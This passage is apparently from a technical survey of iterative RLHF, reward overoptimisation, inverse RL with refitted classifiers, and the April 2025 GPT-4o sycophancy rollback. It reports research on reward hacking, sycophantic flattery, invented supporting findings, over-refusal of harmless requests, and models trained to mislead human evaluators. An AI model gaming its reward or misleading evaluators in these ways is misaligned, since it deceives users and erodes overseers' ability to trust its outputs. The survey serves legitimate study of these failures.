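Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores from the two models, which shows disagreement about the best and worst responses even when the averages match. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the policy's responses had become very different from those in the latest comparisons. Each round corrects the reward model on responses similar to those the policy produced for the comparisons, but further training moves the policy away from such responses again.

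The choice of starting policy for each round had the largest effect. With sampled comparisons, policies that restarted from the SFT model improved in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score didn't get above zero in the third or fourth. By then their responses had become so uniform that reinforcement learning had few alternatives to reinforce, and a better reward model can't help much when a policy rarely produces good responses.

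The blend is a compromise between the two:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous trained policy

Here η sets how much of the last round's training to keep, and the average is over the networks' weights. These policies improved steadily on average, and did better with the larger reward models, but runs that had badly overoptimised didn't recover. Restarting each round from the SFT model avoids the risk of getting stuck this way, but limits every policy to what one round of training can achieve.

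### Reweighting the comparisons already collected

Wolf and colleagues' loop needs new labels every round. Ackermann and colleagues avoid this by reweighting the original comparisons. A pair of responses A and B gets the weight

w = [π(A) / π_SFT(A)] × [π(B) / π_SFT(B)]

where π is the current policy's probability of writing a response and π_SFT is the SFT model's. Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too long, so they do it in stages. The policy trains on 100,000 of its own responses, they refit the reward model with new weights, and they make the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty.

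An 8-billion-parameter gold model judged the summaries of Reddit posts. A 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6 percent after three stages. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the win rate rose from 64.9 to 79.8 percent. The gains on short chat requests were only 3 or 4 points. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent. The three-stage training took about a fifth longer than ordinary PPO.

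A breakdown of the method raises doubts about how much the weights contribute.

| Training, one run each | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the helper network that predicts rewards | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference to the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for about two thirds of the total gain without changing the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues also tried PPO with several weaker KL penalties and none matched the full method, so moving the reference isn't equivalent to weakening the penalty.

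Ackermann and colleagues also used much milder weights than the formula gives. Raw weights vary so much that a few pairs could dominate the fit, so they compressed the weights to keep any from exceeding 10, then raised the result to the power 0.001. A pair that should count six times then counts 1.001 times, and one that should count a millionth as much as usual counts 0.986 times. The weights still have some effect, because whole responses can differ in probability by far larger factors, but the proof that reweighting finds the best-fitting reward model applies to the raw weights.

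The gains also leveled off, with a win rate of 74.4 percent after a fourth stage and 74.9 percent after a fifth. Most of the results come from a single run. The method also requires the probability that the SFT model would write each response, so it can't use comparisons of text from people or unknown models.

### A policy that shapes its own judge

The alternative, collecting fresh comparisons, creates a feedback loop. The policy generates the responses on which the next reward model trains, so it influences its own later scores. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyze the consequences in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*.

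A small change to the policy affects its future score in two ways. It changes which responses the policy writes, and it changes the reward model that will score them. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes only the first into account, because it treats the reward model as fixed. Adding the second gives what Gauthier and colleagues call the effective reward:

effective reward of y = r(y) + g · I(y)

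The first term, r(y), is the current score of response y. The influence of y, I(y), is the direction and amount by which the reward model's parameters would shift if y appeared slightly more often in its training data. The vector g is the direction of parameter shift that would raise the policy's average score fastest. The product of I(y) and g therefore measures how much the policy's average score would rise or fall after retraining if the policy wrote y more often.

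If the labels are honest, retraining lowers the score of an overrated response and raises that of an underrated one. A simplified version of the correction, for a reward model that learns from numerical ratings, makes this explicit:

correction = −(score − true reward) × sensitivity

Sensitivity is how strongly training on a response changes its own score. Suppose response A scores 8 but is worth 4, while B scores 6 and is worth 7, and both have a sensitivity of 0.5. The correction lowers A's score by 2 and raises B's by 0.5, giving effective rewards of 6 and 6.5. Training on the effective reward therefore favours B, whereas the plain score would favour A.

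In one simple case, planning ahead gives exactly the right target. A reward model that fits ratings by least squares, and can shift all its scores up or down freely, has an average error of zero on its training data. If those data are the policy's responses, the model's average score equals the average true reward, so a policy that maximised its score after retraining would maximise the true reward. Comparisons don't guarantee this, because they don't determine the overall level of the scores.

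Without the second term, the policy moves towards whatever the reward model currently overrates. Retraining corrects those scores, but by then the policy has started moving towards another overrated kind of response. If the reward model is too small, or no longer has the old data, correcting its scores in one area can make them worse in another, and the policy can cycle indefinitely without settling on good responses. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. They describe retraining as reinforcing the errors that the policy exploits, which is a little misleading for their own simulations. The labels there are always honest, so bad responses are never labelled as good. Retraining removes the old errors, but new ones appear just as fast.

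In their main simulation, a response is a point in a ten-dimensional space and the true reward has a single peak. The reward model is a network with two layers of 32 units. Each of 4,000 rounds adds five labelled points, and the network trains on the latest 50. Under ordinary training, the policy approached the peak and then drifted away, but with the correction it reached the peak and stayed there.

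The next experiment used a language model with 1 billion parameters. At each of 500 steps, the model wrote eight short responses to a prompt, and the training method picked one for the model to imitate. Standard training picked the response with the highest score, while the two corrected versions first added a correction to the scores. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the final policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA.

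| Version compared with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction from true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction from earlier reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version uses labels from the simulated annotator for all eight responses at every step, while standard training gets a label only for the response it has already picked. Some of the advantage may therefore come from having more labels, and a developer who could collect eight judgements per prompt could simply train the policy to imitate the response people liked best.

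The second version uses no extra labels. It checks how the latest retraining changed the gap between two responses' scores, on the reasoning that a response whose lead just shrank was probably overrated. This estimate had the right sign about 93 percent of the time, but its effect on the answers was small. The win rate was 52.5 percent in a single training run, counting each tie as half a win. The derivation assumes that the reward model always has a single best fit. That assumption failed at all 81 points where Gauthier and colleagues checked it, although the simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full one.

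### Why one loop improved and the other collapsed

Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimisation shrinks from round to round, and Gauthier and colleagues found that ordinary retraining can fail for thousands of rounds, but the two studies used very different retraining loops.

| | Wolf and colleagues, best runs | Gauthier and colleagues, simulation | Gauthier and colleagues, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
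| Rounds | 4 long ones | 4,000 short ones | 500, with one prompt each |
| Comparisons or ratings kept | All | Latest 50 | Latest only |
| Reward model | 70 or 160 million parameters, retrained from the same start | Small network, continually updated | Only the last layer learns |
| Policy starts each round from | SFT model | Latest policy | Latest policy |
| Source of labels | 7-billion-parameter reward model | Exact true reward | Frozen 1-billion-parameter language model |

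Gauthier and colleagues tested two of these differences, using ordinary training without their correction. Widening the reward model's layers from 32 units to 256 largely removed the collapse. Keeping all the old data did too, even with the small network, and the policy came close to the peak. Keeping the latest 500 points instead of 50 didn't reliably help, but by the end 500 points cover only the last 100 of 4,000 rounds. Their paper therefore supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. Retraining goes wrong when the reward model can't represent the true reward and has forgotten most of what it learned earlier.

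Wolf and colleagues' results fit this reading. Their worst configuration, which never recovered, resembled Gauthier and colleagues' loop in that the policy never restarted and the reward model trained on a fixed amount of data. But policies that restarted from the SFT model did well even when the reward model trained on only the latest comparisons. Restarting may make up for some of the reward model's forgetting, since the policy returns to ordinary responses each time and has only one round to find a flaw.

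The necessary size of a reward model is harder to determine. Wolf and colleagues' smaller reward models had a hundredth of the gold model's parameters and still improved over four rounds. People's preferences are surely more complicated than a 7-billion-parameter network, and nobody knows how a commercial assistant's reward model compares with them. Anthropic in 2022 and Meta with Llama 2 kept their earlier comparisons, so their methods were closer to the loop that worked. Nobody seems to have tried the correction in a loop like Wolf and colleagues', and it may add little once developers keep the data and restart the policy.

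*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) argues that a policy's exploitation of its reward model can be useful. It proves that, under certain local conditions, the updates that drive an overoptimising policy further also produce responses that are hard for the current reward model to score, which are the most useful ones to label. But the labels need to come from a source that adds information the reward model lacks. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tests refitting a reward model's last layer on labels derived from the original reward model's own scores. This improved only slightly on ordinary reinforcement learning, which the paper attributes to the recycled labels.

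### Predictions that alter their own data

Statisticians studied loops like these before they turned up in RLHF. They call it performative prediction when a model's predictions change the data it will later be judged on. For example, when a traffic app predicts that a road will be empty, drivers take that road and it fills up. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has caused gives back the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is judged on the data it would cause.

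A retraining loop can stabilize without reaching a good policy. Suppose a policy can write two kinds of response, A worth 5 and B worth 8, but the reward model scores B at 2. The policy writes only A, so no new comparison includes B, and retraining leaves the mistake in place. The reward model is accurate about everything the policy writes, but the loop has settled on the worse response. Gauthier and colleagues view ordinary RLHF as moving toward a stable point of this general kind, and their correction is meant to reach a better one.

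Perdomo and others proved in 2020 that repeated retraining converges quickly if the loss is well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Wolf and colleagues point out that RLHF doesn't generally meet the second condition. Suppose the reference model writes two responses equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 0.001 higher. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the optimal policy still writes the two almost equally often. At the β of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, it writes the higher-scoring response more than 99.99 percent of the time. If retraining then reversed that small difference in score, the optimal policy would switch almost completely to the other response. Real training stops well short of the optimal policy, which makes the loop less sensitive than in this example but also means the theorem can't be used to predict where it ends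 up.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can work even when a model's influence is strong, provided that something in the data doesn't depend on the model. Suppose a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video, and videos with high predictions get better placement. Ten percent of the watch time reflects the video's quality and 90 percent reflects the prediction:

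next prediction = 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × current prediction

If a video's quality is worth 5 minutes and the model first predicts 50, its next two predictions are 45.5 and 41.5. The error shrinks by a tenth each round, so less than a tenth of it is left after 22 rounds. If the model's influence is strong enough that predictions would grow without limit, a penalty on large predictions makes them converge, but they then rank the videos correctly while giving the wrong number of minutes.

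In RLHF, the annotators' judgements could be this stable signal. But Hardt's proof requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data, and a policy stops producing some kinds of response entirely as it is trained. The proof also assumes that the model can fit each case separately, so that seeing some cases more often doesn't make it worse at others. Ackermann and colleagues assume the opposite, and Gauthier and colleagues' small reward model can't fit each case separately.

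Hardt shows that keeping old data can slow the correction of errors when a language model trains on a mixture of real text and text from its predecessors. If a tenth of each round's data is real and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's error again shrinks by a tenth per round. If each round instead adds the same mixture to all the earlier data, reaching a tenth of the original error takes on the order of ten billion rounds, because the old generated text repeats earlier models' mistakes as if they were correct. The advice to keep old data still applies to RLHF, where an old comparison records a judgement that stays valid whichever policy wrote the response, as long as the judge would still agree with it.

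### Judges that are right by definition

A simulated judge applies the same standard every time. Gao et al. and Ackermann et al. also removed random error by always labelling the response with the higher gold-model score as the preferred one. Real annotators make mistakes, disagree with one another and change their standards, so the same number of real comparisons would probably train a reward model less well.

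The gold model also predicts people's preferences imperfectly. Companies train such models on comparisons of fairly ordinary responses, and a heavily trained policy may write things unlike any of them. The curves show where the gold score starts to fall, but people's opinion of the responses may have started to fall earlier. In one example from Ackermann and colleagues, a Reddit user's dog has eaten chocolate. The gold model scores the trained policy's summary of the post higher (−7.1) than the human-written one (−12.7), although only the human-written one mentions the fear that the dog will die. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that in this set-up they care more about the gold score than about what people would prefer.

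Gauthier and colleagues' language-model test is further removed from human judgement. Its "true preference" is how predictable a response is to a frozen copy of Llama, the model the policy started from. The final evaluation used a different model to judge truthfulness, so the training target and the test measured different things.

The gold model, which acts as the simulated judge, can't be wrong in these experiments because its score defines the true reward. If it has picked up a bias from the people whose comparisons trained it, a policy that exploits that bias counts as a success. Annotators in OpenAI's 2019 summarisation project preferred copied sentences. A gold model trained on their labels would have scored such sentences higher too, and four rounds of retraining could have closed the gap between its scores and the retrained reward model's by producing a policy that copied even more.

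## Language models: refitting a reward to demonstrations during training

New preference comparisons are expensive, but a developer may already have thousands of expert responses. Inverse reinforcement learning can reuse these throughout training. The developer trains a classifier to distinguish the experts' responses from the model's, uses its score as the reward, and refits the classifier as the model changes.

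### A classifier as the reward

The idea of refitting a reward during training comes from work on simulated control tasks. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) pointed out that older methods, such as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, solve a full reinforcement learning problem every time they adjust the reward. They proved that this slow procedure amounts to searching for a policy that encounters the same situations and takes the same actions about as often as the expert. To find such a policy faster, they adapted generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

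Suppose 30 percent of expert responses to some kind of question include a worked example, but only 10 percent of the model's do. Given equal numbers of expert and model responses, the best classifier assigns a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75 percent that a response with a worked example came from an expert. For a response without one, the probability is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9) = 44 percent. If the reward is the logarithm of this probability, the rewards are −0.29 with a worked example and −0.83 without, so the model starts to include more worked examples.

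With a frozen classifier, training keeps pushing the model toward worked examples, and the model could end up putting one in every response. A refitted classifier would then give such responses a 0.3 / (0.3 + 1) = 23 percent chance of coming from an expert, and a reward of −1.47. With refitting, the pressure disappears when 30 percent of the model's responses contain a worked example, because every response then gets a 50 percent chance and the same reward.

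Maximum-entropy methods have another problem with language because they need Z, a sum over every possible response. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates Z from the current model's responses, weighting each by exp(reward) divided by the model's probability of writing it. A classifier avoids Z, but not every language-model project has refitted its classifier. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes one that used a classifier to pick the best of several responses but did not train the classifier and the model together.

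### Eight features and 4,000 demonstrations

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use a classifier simple enough to inspect. Despite the title, an AI model wrote the demonstrations. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data twice, once for adults and once for children. The method, PARED, reduces each response to eight numbers:

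- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model assigns
- the proportions of five topics, which an algorithm identifies from the words used
- the length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words

For each audience, a logistic classifier D takes these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, and estimates the chance that GPT-5.1 wrote the response. The reward is

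r = log D(features of the response)

Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a batch of responses.
2. PARED refits the classifier, giving half the weight to recent responses and their matching demonstrations and half to the data from the start of training.
3. The refitted classifier scores the batch.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model, with a KL penalty.

This classifier can do no better than chance if and only if the model and the demonstrations have the same average for each of these quantities. PARED is therefore close to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, but it also matches squares and products of the features.

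Wiliński and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the results. The table shows how often Gemini chose the trained model's response over the starting model's, excluding ties.

| Further training | Without SFT first | After SFT on the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% |
| DPO, demonstrations against the model's responses | 46.9% | 82.0% |
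| Reinforcement learning on the two scores alone | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED worked best after SFT. On its own it did worse than SFT, which uses every word of the demonstrations, whereas PARED uses only eight numbers. Training on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores alone after SFT made the model worse, so learning how GPT-5.1 balances the features seems to have helped. On another small model, Gemma 3 4B, however, training on the two scores after SFT reached 75.9 percent, while PARED reached only 61.8 percent.

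The lead over DPO is also uncertain, because the 95 percent intervals overlap and don't include variation between training runs. It is also unclear whether closer imitation produced the gain. When PARED followed SFT, the win rate rose even though the model's features moved further from those of the demonstrations overall. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may reflect a style or length that the AI judge favors.

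### A shortcut through length

Their clearest evidence for refitting is a comparison with a frozen classifier. At the start of training, the classifier gave longer responses a higher score, other things being equal. When it was kept frozen from that point, the SFT model's responses grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. By the end, the frozen classifier ranked the model's response above GPT-5.1's in about 92 percent of pairs, but the model's win rate against the starting model, as scored by the judge, fell to 58.1 percent, well below that of SFT alone.

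With refitting, responses grew only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the win rate reached 85.8 percent. Refitting limited the same kind of overoptimisation that Ibarz and colleagues saw with frozen reward models in Atari games, but here the correction needed no new labels, because the demonstrations already showed how long a good response should be.

When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, refitting made little difference. The win rate was 83.7 percent with the frozen classifier and 84.6 percent with the refitted one. An engineer who had noticed the shortcut could therefore have fixed it by deleting one feature, but refitting doesn't require anyone to notice it in advance.

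### A judge that reads the whole answer

The simple classifier's eight features can't show whether a calculation is right. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) replaces that classifier with a language model that reads the final answer. Apart from a format check, the only reward is this model's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the reference set.

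On four-digit multiplication, this method reached 94.9 percent accuracy, about the same as the 93.8 percent from training with a program that checks the answers. SFT on the same answers reached 0.5 percent. Once the model's answers look like the reference answers, errors are among the few differences a judge can still detect. For example, it could learn that the reference answers never give an even product for two odd numbers.

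The size of the judge matters. On a harder arithmetic puzzle, training with a 32-billion-parameter judge reached 87.8 percent, compared with 71.8 percent for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and 85.8 percent for the checking program. The runs with learned judges also lasted longer than those with the program. In a chemistry task, plain SFT beat both, so the method isn't always worth using.

Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write research abstracts, using biomedical abstracts as references but not telling the model the subject. With a frozen judge, 125 of 128 final abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept learning, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics stayed varied. The two judges were also different language models and gave their verdicts in different forms, so freezing may not explain the whole difference.

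The two models are hard to keep in balance. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates the classifier several times for each policy update and mixes in older responses, because a classifier that lags behind the policy gives a noisy reward that the policy can exploit. Bou and colleagues address the opposite problem by skipping updates when the judge becomes too accurate, because a judge that confidently rejects everything the model writes gives it little indication of which attempts were better.

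### Fitting demonstrations and comparisons together

The standard pipeline uses demonstrations for SFT and comparisons for the reward model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit one reward function to both. They maximise

w × (fit of π to the demonstrations) + (fit of r to the comparisons)

where π is the best policy for the reward r under a KL penalty, and w sets how much the demonstrations count. Both fits are log-likelihoods.

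Each update of the reward model has two parts. The first raises the reward of a demonstration and lowers that of a new response from the current policy, so it adapts as the policy changes. The second is the usual Bradley-Terry update on a stored comparison. The comparison shows which of two imperfect responses is worse and can show where the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses lies, which good examples alone often don't show.

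Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two equally good responses, A and B. Experts wrote each one 50 times, but A happened to win six of ten comparisons. After SFT, the policy produces A half the time. Training with the reward model then raises this to 60 percent (with β = 1), as if the ten comparisons were as reliable as the hundred demonstrations. The joint method pools the demonstrations and comparisons, so it produces A 56/110, or about 51 percent, of the time.

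If both kinds of data instead favour A by 60 to 40, the standard pipeline counts the preference twice and gives A 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69 percent, while the joint method gives it 60 percent. The joint method's result is better only if the aim is to match the experts' proportions. A developer who wants the better response as often as possible might prefer 69 percent.

In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model and 10,000 demonstrations, a larger reward model scored the results:

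| Comparisons | Standard RLHF | Joint method |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.710 | 1.167 |
| 10,000 | 0.896 | 1.190 |

The lead shrank with more comparisons, as one would expect if the demonstrations were making up for missing ones. In a separate test with 7-billion-parameter models, the jointly trained reward model picked the better answer to reasoning questions 76.8 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for one trained on comparisons alone. On chat and safety questions, the two models scored within about a point of each other.

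### Working out what a trained model was rewarded for

Inverse reinforcement learning can also help to inspect a model after RLHF. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, compare a model's responses from before and after this training. For each prompt, a reward network sees one response from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to pick out the first:

P(response i is from the trained model) = exp(R_i) / (sum of exp(R_j) over all five)

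A response gets a high reward if the trained model is much more likely to produce it than the original model was. DPO's implicit reward measures the same change in probability, but here a separate network computes the reward, and researchers can analyze that network's components.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on models trained with five known reward models. Rankings from the recovered and true rewards had correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. The team also retrained the original model on each recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred the resulting responses to those of the model trained on the true reward 46 to 49 percent of the time, so it favored the two about equally.

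To find shortcuts, the researchers split the recovered reward into contributions from many features and looked for those that contributed unusually heavily to known examples of exploitation. In a model that had learned to write too much, they found 22 such features, covering needless elaboration, restatement, caveats and list-like padding. In another model that was too cautious, penalising the suspicious features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 percent.

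The recovered reward is still only one possible explanation of the model's behaviour. Beigi and colleagues prove that the model's responses determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, but they assume the trained model is exactly the best policy under a KL penalty. Real training doesn't reach that optimum, so a habit that arose by accident can look like something the reward model scored highly. DPO's derivation shows that for any change in behaviour, there is some reward that would explain it, so a good fit doesn't prove that the model is pursuing that reward or would follow it in unfamiliar situations.

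Beigi and colleagues reply that they need only a faithful account of how the behaviour changed. That standard is reasonable for finding padding, but the reward doesn't show whether a caveat is padding or a useful warning. People have to decide that, and the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of exploitation, so it can miss a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

### What the demonstrations can't reveal

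Refitting can stop a model from scoring higher than the experts on a feature, but it doesn't check whether the model earns its score. Suppose the demonstrations average 8 out of 10 for helpfulness, and the model learns a trick that gets 9.5 from the scoring model. A refitted classifier treats such high scores as a sign that the model wrote the response, and lowers the reward for them. But if the trick gets exactly 8, the classifier can't distinguish it from honest help.

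The classifier also can't distinguish a better response from one that is just different. If GPT-5.1's demonstrations tend to leave out a warning that children need, a response that includes it is easier to recognise as coming from the model being trained, and refitting may lower that response's reward. The driver whose demonstrations contained careless near-collisions posed the same problem.

Sometimes a text doesn't contain the evidence needed to judge it. In their last experiment, Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant applications from only a title. When people with biomedical training saw a real abstract next to a generated one, they mistook the real one for the fake 55 percent of the time, no better than guessing. During training, the generated abstracts had begun to cite "purported preliminary findings" in support of their hypotheses.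 Real abstracts mention such findings, but the model had none, and the judge had no way to check whether they existed. Further refitting can only make such inventions more convincing. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the model and the judge, but someone would have to supply those results for every abstract.

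## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings and flattery

Users of a chat assistant rate its replies for free, unlike paid annotators. In April 2025, OpenAI added such ratings to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

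### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest description of the update. The company tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one model. It trains that model with several reward signals, which can reflect whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

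The offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users got the new model, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and they worried more about the model's tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI trusted the numbers over the testers' impressions and later said this was "the wrong call".

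The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to improve. A good result could mean that users were better off, or only that the model had learned to get better ratings.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The news report *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes users' complaints that the model had become obsequious. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

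OpenAI knows what it changed and what its tests showed, but its explanation of the flattery is tentative. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, published on May 2, it gave an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports retraining the model without the user ratings, a test that would have shown how much they mattered.

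### How an added reward reverses a ranking

People usually rate a reply right after reading it, before they can find out whether the advice was any good. Suppose someone plans to quit their job to start a business and asks ChatGPT for an opinion. Response A points out that the business has no customers yet, and response B calls the plan brilliant. The primary reward favours A, but users are more likely to give B a thumbs-up. The total reward is

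primary reward + w × user-rating reward

where w is the weight on user ratings.

| Response | Primary reward | User-rating reward | Total, w = 0.1 | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, candid | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B, flattering | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The primary reward is higher for A by the same amount in every column, but B has the higher combined reward once w passes 0.5. If the SFT model writes A and B equally often and β is 1, the best policy writes A 69 percent of the time at the lowest w and 35 percent at the highest.

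Testing changes separately can miss such a reversal. With the user ratings at a weight of 0.3, B's total is 1.6, still below A's. Suppose another change, tested without the user ratings, raises B's total from 1.0 to 1.5, which is also below A's. With both changes, B's total is 2.1, and B overtakes A. Changes that "had looked beneficial individually", in OpenAI's words, could have produced a sycophantic model in this way.

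In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's assistant would react to a reply with a heart. To measure the effect of adding this reward, they trained three models that differed only in its weight, while the weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They tested each model on at least a million prompts from real users.

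| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give a heart to about one reply in a thousand, so a 28 percent increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Helpfulness fell although its weight stayed the same and each reward had its own set of prompts, and safety scores also fell. The replies became more cheerful, and both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart to the last reply of a conversation, and the model with the highest weight learned to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in several turns in a row.

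The experiment supports OpenAI's idea that a new reward can weaken an old one, but it didn't measure sycophancy, so it doesn't show that thumbs ratings caused the flattery. Han and colleagues suggest combining the rewards more safely by pursuing hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high. In the example above, a minimum primary reward of 1.5 would rule out B however much users liked it. Llama 2's rule of switching to the safety score on risky prompts also kept one reward from outweighing another.

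### What people and reward models favour

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had already found that paid annotators tended to prefer responses that agreed with the user. They took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons from 2022 and had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A simple model predicted the annotators' choices from these features with 71.3 percent accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful responses.

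The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response won 45 percent of the time. People also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had picked each agreeing response as the best of 4,096 attempts, so these figures apply to very persuasive flattery, and ordinary agreeing responses would probably win less often.

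Optimizing responses with such a reward model doesn't always increase sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes, though it already did both to some extent. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the chosen responses repeated the user's mistakes less often.

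Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that light training makes agreement with a false belief more common if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. They scored 64 responses of each kind per prompt with public reward models and found that agreeing responses had the higher average on 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

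Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20 percent of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correction. The best policy agrees 29 percent of the time when β is 1 and 97 percent when β is 0.1. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from agreeing responses, and derive the smallest one that prevents any increase:

penalty = β × log(average of exp(r/β) for agreeing responses / average of exp(r/β) for correcting responses)

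If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the example, the result is a penalty of 0.5, which brings agreement back to 20 percent but no lower. Developers would need a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

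They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate replies to their own messages, because someone who holds a misconception may favour a reply that shares it. Sharma and colleagues' annotators judged replies to misconceptions someone else had stated. Users who give thumbs ratings are judging replies to their own messages, so if the conjecture is right, they favour agreement more than those annotators did.

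Sycophancy also has sources other than preference comparisons. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to continue text rarely dropped a correct answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so more often. That further training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

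### Wrong answers that look right

Approval can also reward mistakes that the evaluator doesn't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this with two tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a similar-sized model wrote a program, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, which they could test with their own cases.

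For the reading task, one reward model was trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Human judgements of programs were too few to train a reward model, so a program earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple tests evaluators tended to write.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
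|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

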